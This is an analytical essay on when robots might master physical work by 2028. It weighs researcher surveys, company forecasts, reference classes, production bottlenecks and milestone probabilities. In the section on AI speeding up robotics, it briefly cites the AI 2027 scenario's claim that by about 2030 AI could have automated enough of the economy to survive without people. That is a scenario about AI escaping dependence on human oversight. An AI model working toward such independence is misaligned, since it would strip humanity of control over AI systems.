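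Robotics needs both grind and new ideas. Equipping a factory to build a finished design is mostly grind, so Tesla's estimate of a year or longer to reach full production deserves some weight once the design stops changing. Forecasts about the AI don't deserve the same weight, because Musk says Tesla is still working on problems with the AI's basic architecture. One of the main reasons forecasts differ so much is disagreement over whether touch needs a new idea, as Brooks believes, or only more data.

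### What did AI researchers expect of robots?

In 2016, Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 352 AI researchers about when AI would be able to do particular tasks. A 2023 survey had 2,778 respondents. For each task, respondents estimated when a well-funded laboratory would have an even chance of being able to do it, so a good demonstration would count as success. The table shows the median answers, converted to dates.

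| Task | Survey | Median date | Outcome by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as a clothes-shop worker | 2016 | 2022 | Not yet |
| Beat the fastest people over 5 km of city streets, with a two-legged robot | 2016 | 2028 | Not yet due |
| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics contest | 2016 | 2050 | Done |
| Install the electrical wiring in a new home | 2023 | 2040 | Not yet due |
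| Solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem | 2023 | 2050 | Done (Riemann hypothesis) |

Robots have already missed the forecast date for folding laundry by more than four years. They can fold it, but Weave's machine takes 30 to 90 minutes to do a job that a shop worker would finish much sooner. Progress on running has been better, and the forecast date of 2028 looks plausible because robots have already beaten Usain Bolt's time over 100 metres. Legged robots have benefited from good simulation.

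In 2023, the researchers expected a robot to wire a house ten years before AI solved a Millennium Prize problem. AI solved one first, 24 years earlier than they forecast, and no robot is close to wiring a house. Adding a few years to every forecast would therefore have made the laundry forecast more accurate and the mathematics forecasts even less accurate.

The wording of a question can affect a forecast more than the respondents' knowledge does. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave an even chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the question asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. An occupation is largely a set of tasks, so the 69-year gap suggests that many respondents had no firm view. Both questions include physical work, so the survey is also a poor basis for predicting when robotics will be mastered.

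### Why do makers promise early dates?

Psychologists call one cause the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take even when similar projects have run late. Buehler, Griffin and Ross demonstrated it in 1994 with students writing a thesis. The students took 56 days on average, though they had expected to need 34, or 49 if everything went as badly as it possibly could.

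People make this mistake because they plan by imagining the steps they know about. A robot engineer can list the new gearbox, the better gripper and the next training run, but can't list the many rare faults that customers will find. Armstrong and Sotala cite the same research as evidence that managers estimate projects fairly well when they are not directly involved.

Incentives also favour early forecasts. An early date helps a company raise money and recruit engineers now, and the embarrassment of missing it comes later and is often mild. A tight deadline can also make staff work faster, so an executive may announce one without expecting to meet it. Sceptics have incentives too. Some, like Brooks, sell competing robots, and those who turn out to be wrong rarely have to answer to investors.

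The forecasts that get the most attention would probably be too early even if every company gave an honest and unbiased guess. Suppose ten companies each estimate when a home robot will be ready, and their guesses scatter around the true date of 2032 with a standard deviation of three years. On average, the earliest guess will be about 4.6 years too early, in 2027. The company that made it will probably get the most press coverage and much of the investment.

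### Choosing a reference class

The usual remedy for the planning fallacy is reference-class forecasting, which the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg developed for large construction projects. The forecaster finds similar past projects, bases an initial estimate on how long they took, and then adjusts it for anything special about the new project.

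Kahneman's own experience shows why this helps. He was on a team writing a school textbook, and its members all guessed that they would finish in about two years. He then asked a colleague on the team how comparable teams had fared. About 40% had never finished, and the rest had taken seven to ten years. The colleague had known this when he guessed about two years himself. The team finished the book eight years later.

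The method works well for school textbooks because there are many similar ones, but general-purpose robots have no obvious class to be compared with. The table tries three possible classes and counts from September 2026, when Figure's humanoid completed 56% of its chores in homes it had never entered.

| Reference class | How long it took | Date if robots repeat it |
|---|---|---|
| Coding agents | Under 3 years from Devin's video to wide professional use | 2029 |
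| Self-driving cars | 13 years from DARPA's Urban Challenge to driverless rides for the public, 19 to ten cities | 2039, then 2045 |
| New hardware, by Brooks's estimate | Over 20 years from a well-engineered product to mass adoption | after 2046 |

The forecast date depends as much on the starting point as on the reference class. Six of the eleven finalists (55%) completed the Urban Challenge in 2007, so it seems a fair match for Figure's 56%. If we instead compare Figure's test with the perfect ride that Brooks took in 2012, the public service comes in 2034. The rows also end at different milestones, and mass adoption is much harder to reach than a service in one city.

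People who expect capable robots around 2029 are in effect assuming that robots will develop as fast as software, while those who expect them in the 2040s are assuming the pace of machinery. A general-purpose robot combines software and machinery, and it also has to handle rare situations, as a self-driving car does. Mastery as defined here will therefore take as long as the slowest of these to develop. A company with a narrower product can avoid some of these problems. One fixed Sawyer robot, made by Brooks's former company, ran for 35,236 hours in an Oregon factory, more than half the combined working hours of all Agility's Digit robots. A learned policy on a robot like that might well follow the timetable for software.

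Whichever reference class we choose, the forecasts we remember may not be representative. Writers have repeated Simon's chess prediction for decades because it is funny. Few people quote Coulom's estimate that Go would take ten more years, or Moravec's correct forecast about robot vacuum cleaners. Predictions that machines will never do something usually have no date, so they don't enter the count.

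Even a complete list of forecasts can mislead if the event hasn't happened yet. In Armstrong and Sotala's database, 15 forecasts of human-level AI had failed by 2012 and none had succeeded. But this was the only possible result, because a forecast can't prove right or too late until human-level AI arrives. The same applies to general-purpose robots. Every forecast of them that has come due was too early, which would be true whether they were two years away or 50.

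A list of forecasts fixed before the outcomes were known gives a better measure of accuracy. Brooks has kept a list of 20 predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. By January 2026, the dates for 18 had passed, and none had come true. This is strong evidence against executives' dates, but weaker than 18 independent failures would be, because the same enthusiasm influenced all the companies. The surveys of AI researchers also recorded forecasts in advance, and some of those were much too early while others were much too late.

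## Who expects what by 2028, and could AI speed robotics up?

Most forecasts that give a date for a breakthrough in robotics come from people who sell robots, or the chips and software that go into them. The forecasts also describe very different achievements.

| Forecaster | What the company sells | What the forecaster expects | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen Huang, Nvidia | Chips and simulators for robots | Humanoids match human ability | 2026 |
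| Wang Xingxing, Unitree | Humanoids and robot dogs | Robots do about 80% of tasks in unfamiliar places | late 2027 to late 2029 |
| Wang He, Galbot | Humanoids | Robots do 70% to 80% of everyday tasks without special training | around 2028 |
| Chief executive of Neura Robotics | Humanoids and robot arms | Robots take over every physical task | 2028 to 2031 |
| Sergey Levine, Physical Intelligence | Robot control software | A robot runs a household on its own | around 2030 |
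| Jonathan Hurst, Agility Robotics | Warehouse humanoids | Robots do useful work in homes | around 2036 |

At the CES trade show in January 2026, Huang answered "This year" when asked how long humanoids would take to match human-level ability, according to TechSpot (2026). Less than four weeks remain for that forecast to come true. In the same session, he called fine motor skills "extremely hard" and expected them to come after walking and grasping. A robot without fine motor skills can't match people at most manual work, so he may have meant something much weaker than human-level ability.

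Neura's chief executive made the broadest claim. In August 2026 he said that AI and robotics would take "every physical task in the next 2-5 years", without exception (Tom's Guide, *Physical AI and robotics will take every physical task*). Wang He's date of around 2028 comes from *Unitree CEO Says Humanoid Robots Near 'ChatGPT Moment'* (Jungco, 2026).

None of these people predicts mastery by 2028 in the sense used here. Wang He's forecast is for 2028, but a robot could pass his test and still fail at a quarter of everyday tasks. Neura's chief executive is talking about all physical work, but 2028 is only the earliest date in his range.

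Levine, who co-founded Physical Intelligence, told Dwarkesh Patel in September 2025 that his median estimate for when a robot could run a household by itself was about 2030. Hurst, who co-founded Agility, thinks it will take another ten years before robots can do useful work in homes, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article. Agility sells to warehouses and factories, so pessimism about home robots does little harm to its business.

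### Wang Xingxing's moving date

Wang Xingxing has changed his forecast several times in little more than a year. In August 2025 he expected the breakthrough within five years at the latest, as Quiroz-Gutierrez recalled. In July 2026 he put it two to three years away at the fastest, according to TechNews' *宇樹：具身智慧「ChatGPT 時刻」或最快 2~3 年內到來* (2026). In August 2026, the day after Unitree's shares began trading, he added that it could take five or even ten years. By October 12 he thought it might take only one or two, according to 胡's *GPT-7可能将具身智能问题打穿”，机器人爆发会提前到来吗？* (2026). The latest date he allowed moved from 2030 to 2036 and then to 2028.

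OpenAI's release of GPT-6 Astra explains much of the last change. Wang said Unitree had tried GPT-6 on its robots with fairly good results, and that GPT-7 might solve the whole problem next year. He also said his biggest mistake of the past decade was not believing in AI enough. But "fairly good" is too vague to show how often the robots succeeded, and in the same discussion he said that robots still generalise poorly and work inefficiently. He thinks data from real robots remain crucial for the last few centimetres of a movement, and a better language model may not supply those data.

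Headlines have made Unitree CEO Wang Xingxing's forecast sound firmer than it was. On October 22 he gave a range of "1-2 or 2-3 years", according to 界面's *宇树科技王兴兴：目前物理AI已经看到被击穿的苗头* (2026). The next day's headline in China Daily, *Unitree chief says humanoid AI's 'ChatGPT moment' arriving in 1-2 yrs* (2026), left out the "2-3 years". TechRadar's *Unitree CEO says robotics breakthrough could happen in 2027* had already reduced his earlier remarks to a single year.

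### Doubters and forecasting sites

Some of the best-known doubters give no date, so their forecasts can't be scored. Yann LeCun, one of the pioneers of deep learning, said in January 2026 that no company building humanoids has any idea how to make them smart enough to be useful. He has founded a company to develop world models, which he considers a better route. Asked about predictions such as robots surpassing human surgeons within five years, Ken Goldberg told The Robot Report that robots are advancing quickly, "but not that quickly".

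In *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario of AI development, household robots reach their "Waymo-2025" phase between 2028 and 2030. A home robot at that stage would be a good product for some households, with help from remote staff, but would still be far from mastery.

Forecasting sites such as Metaculus, where many people estimate the same date or probability, at least require a written test. A long-running Metaculus question about general AI requires a system to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari from written instructions, given suitable robot hardware. Under the rules, "a single demonstration of this ability" is enough, so the question tests for the first of the five milestones, not reliability. The same system must also pass a long conversation test and two written tests, so the crowd's date is not a forecast about robots alone.

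### Why AI might make robotics much faster

Robotics research includes a lot of work that AI can already do, such as writing control code, setting up simulations and analysing failures. *Eureka* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2023) tested one part of this by having GPT-4 write the scoring rules from which simulated robots learn by practice. Its rules worked better than ones written by human experts on 83% of 29 tasks, and a simulated hand learned to spin a pen. Today's models are far stronger than GPT-4 was, though the hand existed only in a simulator.

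Wang says human engineers still train and adjust robot models, and he wants to automate the whole loop. AI could write the code, run the training and put the result on a robot, leaving people to score how well the robot did. Unitree is already working on a version in which AI also does some of the scoring.

How much this would help depends partly on how good AI becomes at research. In *AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and three co-authors, AI surpasses the best human programmers in March 2027 and the best humans at every cognitive task by December. A robot economy follows in 2028 and 2029. Co-author Scott Alexander wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that by about 2030 AI could have automated enough of the economy to survive without people.

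The scenario showed roughly what its authors considered the most likely course of events. Their median dates for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people at cognitive work, were later, ranging from 2028 to 2035, as Kokotajlo and Lifland explain in a note. Their group has since revised its forecasts several times. One milestone it forecasts is the "automated coder", an AI so useful that a leading laboratory would sooner lay off all its human programmers than stop using it. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028.

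The next revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), estimates that events are moving at 70% to 90% of the scenario's pace. It also gives a simple way to calculate a date for the automated coder. The method uses *U*, the factor by which AI speeds up a laboratory's programmers, and assumes that *U* − 1, the gain over working without AI, doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo's best guesses are that *U* is now 2, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a *U* of 20. The gain then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Starting in mid-2026, it would reach 19 in spring 2028.

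The result depends heavily on the starting value. METR found speed-ups of only 1.04 to 1.2 times in one study, though it thought these figures were too low because enthusiastic AI users were less likely to take part. If *U* were 1.2, the same method would give a date of spring 2029. All the group's forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down.

Damon Binder, a researcher at the funder Coefficient Giving, makes the strongest recent case that robots would soon follow an AI able to do every remote job. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that such an AI could also operate a robot, because some remote jobs already demand spatial reasoning, physical prediction and real-time control. He thinks hardware is not the obstacle, because even simple tools can do demanding work when a competent mind controls them. People have handled radioactive material through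 remote manipulators since the late 1940s, and amputees farm and weld with prostheses that consist of two rigid fingers on a cable.

Binder then uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to calculate how fast a fully automated economy could grow. He finds that physical output could double roughly every year, or in well under two years once he includes construction delays. Making robots ten times more expensive hardly changes this, since they are a small part of what such an economy produces. The incentive to build them would be very strong, because a $30,000 robot that replaced $30 of labour every hour of the day would pay for itself in six weeks, or in twelve weeks at half a person's output.

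The research organisation Forethought has studied the same possibility. In *When will AI transform the physical world?*, Davidson and MacAskill divide an industrial explosion into three phases. AI first directs human workers, then robots and factories reproduce themselves, and finally machines build things atom by atom. The first phase matters in the near future because it doesn't require good robots. An AI that can talk a technician through an unfamiliar repair would make robot laboratories and factories more productive long before any robot could do the repair.

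### Why factories and tests might set the pace

Binder's argument depends on AGI arriving, and he says nobody knows whether that will happen in 2030 or 2050. He calls a few years' delay in adopting AGI "a rounding error" compared with that uncertainty. But a delay of that length could decide what happens by 2028.

His evidence about hardware also looks weaker given how people struggle to do chores with today's robots. Remote operators can take minutes to load a few dishes, and even experienced ones sometimes fail to fold a shirt, which suggests that a competent mind isn't enough. Headsets and controllers cause some of the difficulty, and an AI wouldn't need them, but it would still have to work with hands that have little sense of touch and break often. Despite its title, the World Economic Forum's *'The hardest advances in robotics are behind us'* (2026) quotes Tye Brady, chief technologist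 at Amazon Robotics, who calls handling objects "almost a holy grail" of the field.

Even excellent robots would take time to build in large numbers. In *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?*, Denain and Rivière (2026) suppose that robots suddenly become so useful at the end of 2027 that money no longer limits production. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if everything goes quickly, and two years or more in most Western countries. Converting a car plant can take as little as six months.

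The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that turn a motor's fast, weak spin into slow, strong movement. A humanoid needs 20 to 40 of them. The world's entire current supply would be enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year. Hands with many motors could triple the number of reducers in each robot, which would cut the number of humanoids to about 170,000 a year, though fingers use smaller gears than hips and knees.

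Denain and Rivière conclude that manufacturers could clearly reach 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. They checked this against wartime production. American fighter plane output grew 1.25-fold a year before the Second World War and 2.8-fold a year during it. Synthetic rubber took four years to grow from almost nothing into an industry, even with government money. Their estimate assumes that ordinary engineers and managers run the factories, whereas Binder expects AI-run industry to make tens of millions of robots within a few years of AGI. In both forecasts, most of the robots arrive after 2028.

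Suppose an AI finishes a flawless design for a household robot on January 1, 2027. Building the factory takes six to nine months. Checking that hands from the production line last six months takes another six, and a pilot in customers' homes takes six more. The robot goes on sale between July and October 2028 if the engineers don't have to change the design after a test. If the hands fail after four months, the new ones need their own six-month test, and the launch probably slips into 2029.

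A company could save time by running the wear test and the pilot together, or by working the hands harder so they wear out sooner. Some companies already have factories, which helps too. But the schedule includes no research, so smarter researchers can't shorten it much.

### The bottleneck arithmetic

A formula from computing known as Amdahl's law shows how far one slow part holds back the rest. Let *d* be the share of development time that goes into digital work, such as coding and simulation, and let AI make that work *k* times faster while physical work stays the same. The whole project then goes faster by a factor of

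1 / ((1 − *d*) + *d* / *k*)

If 40% of the time is digital and AI makes it ten times faster, the factor is 1 / (0.6 + 0.04), or about 1.6. Even infinitely fast digital work would raise it only to 1.7, because the other 60% still takes as long as before. (The 40% is an assumption, and the true share surely differs between a company training policies and one building hands.)

*AI 2027* describes a similar bottleneck in software. By September 2027 in the scenario, a laboratory runs 300,000 copies of an AI researcher, each thinking about 50 times as fast as a person. They are equivalent to 15 million researchers, but progress is only about 50 times faster because the copies must wait for computing power to run experiments. A robotics laboratory would also have to wait for robots.

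Optimists can reply that the physical share could shrink. Better simulators would let engineers test a grip on a computer instead of on a bench, and better designs would need fewer prototypes. If half of the physical work moved into simulation, the digital share would rise from 40% to 70%.

| Digital share of the work | Speed-up if digital work is 10 times faster | Speed-up if it is 100 times faster | Length of a ten-year project at 10 times |
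|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 1.6 | 1.7 | 6.4 years |
| 70% | 2.7 | 3.3 | 3.7 years |
| 90% | 5.3 | 9.2 | 1.9 years |

Moving physical work into simulation therefore helps much more than further speeding up work that is already digital. Walking robots are an example today, since they can do most of their practice in simulation.

Companies can also speed up the physical work by buying more robots. Doubling the pace of physical work would raise the overall speed-up from 1.6 to 2.9 if the digital share stayed at 40%. More robots help with work a fleet can share, such as running 3,000 trials, but not with finding out whether a robot hand lasts a year or waiting for a committee to publish a safety standard.

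If Hurst is right that useful home robots would otherwise take ten years, development would have to go almost five times faster for them to arrive by the end of 2028. The table shows that this requires a digital share of nearly 90%. With Levine's date of 2030, development would have to go only about twice as fast, which requires a digital share of 56%. But Levine may already have counted some help from AI, in which case applying the speed-up to his date would count that help twice.

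### Where do the two sides really disagree?

In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander separates obstacles that slow AI progress itself, such as a lack of computing power, from those that slow the use of AI in the economy, such as regulation and the time it takes to build factories. Someone can therefore expect fast AI progress but slow adoption. Nobody disputes that AI will help roboticists, and the disagreement about robots is over a few narrower questions that evidence could settle.

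One question is whether software or hardware holds robots back. To find out, companies could give skilled operators the best available controls and have them do a full day's chores through an existing robot. If the operators finished most of the work at half their normal speed, people who think robot hands are the main obstacle should expect robotics to be mastered sooner. If they kept failing, Binder's claim that hardware is good enough would be hard to defend.

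Wang and LeCun also differ over whether general AI models can make up for missing robot data. Figure's humanoid completed 56% of its chores in rented homes. If GPT-7 controlled the same robot in similar homes and completed 80% without new robot recordings, LeCun's view would look much weaker. If the success rate stayed near 56%, Wang would have little reason to expect a breakthrough within a year or two.

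The estimate of how much AI could speed robotics up depends most on how useful simulation is for training robot hands. Developers could train one policy entirely in a simulator and another on real recordings, then test both on the same tasks with cloth, cables and wet dishes. Equal results would suggest that most physical testing can move onto computers. If the simulator-trained policy did much worse, the share of work done on computers would probably stay low.

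People also disagree about whether reliability will keep improving one nine at a time, with each nine cutting failures tenfold. Karpathy's experience at Tesla suggests that each nine takes 20 to 30 months. That pace would clearly be out of date for robots if a company published the interventions per hour for a hundred robots doing the same job, and the rate fell tenfold in six months. No company has yet published such a record for a humanoid fleet.

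### A forecast by milestone

A forecast of mastery has to combine several milestones, usually by multiplying their probabilities. The example below does this for the end of 2028. Its numbers are judgements, chosen mainly to show how the calculation works.

Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that AI greatly speeds up robotics before then (the fast case), and that otherwise robots improve at about their recent pace (the slow case). Suppose also that the milestones are independent of one another within each case.

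| Milestone by the end of 2028 | Fast case | Slow case | Overall, on its own | Overall, if the earlier ones happen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robots do 80% of requested chores in unfamiliar homes | 90% | 30% | 45% | 45% |
| Robots work 99% of the time and seldom break down | 50% | 5% | 16% | 28% |
| Robots can do most kinds of physical work | 40% | 2% | 12% | 37% |
| Robots cost less than people for most of that work | 50% | 10% | 20% | 50% |

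Figure's 56% on three familiar chores makes the first milestone plausible, but handling a wide range of tasks looks much harder. Epoch AI's *Where Autonomy Works* reviewed 11 industrial and household tasks in early 2026 and found that only one, picking and placing varied items in warehouses, was in full commercial use. Robots had managed only parts of cooking a simple meal or assembling furniture. Epoch AI considers applying learned skills to new objects, places and tasks the main bottleneck.

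Multiplying the probabilities in the last column gives a 2.3% chance that all four milestones happen. Multiplying those in the column before it, as if the milestones were independent, gives less than 0.2%, more than ten times too low.

The mistake is ignoring how each success would change the odds of the later steps. If robots passed the test in unfamiliar homes, the chance that we were in the fast case would rise from 25% to 50%. If they also became dependable, it would rise to about 91%, and the remaining milestones would look far more likely than they do today. Anyone can make an achievement seem impossible by splitting it into enough steps and multiplying separate guesses.

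The opposite mistake is to treat the milestones as a single event. Someone who takes robots' 45% chance of passing Wang's test as the chance of mastering robotics overestimates it by a factor of 20.

The result depends mostly on the chance of the fast case. Raising that chance from one in four to one in two doubles the final figure to about 4.5%. Even in the fast case, all four milestones happen by the end of 2028 only 9% of the time, because two years is little time to run wear tests, build new factories and teach robots skills they have barely begun to learn. A forecaster who thinks mastery by 2028 is more likely than not would have to give each milestone about an 85% chance once the earlier ones had happened.
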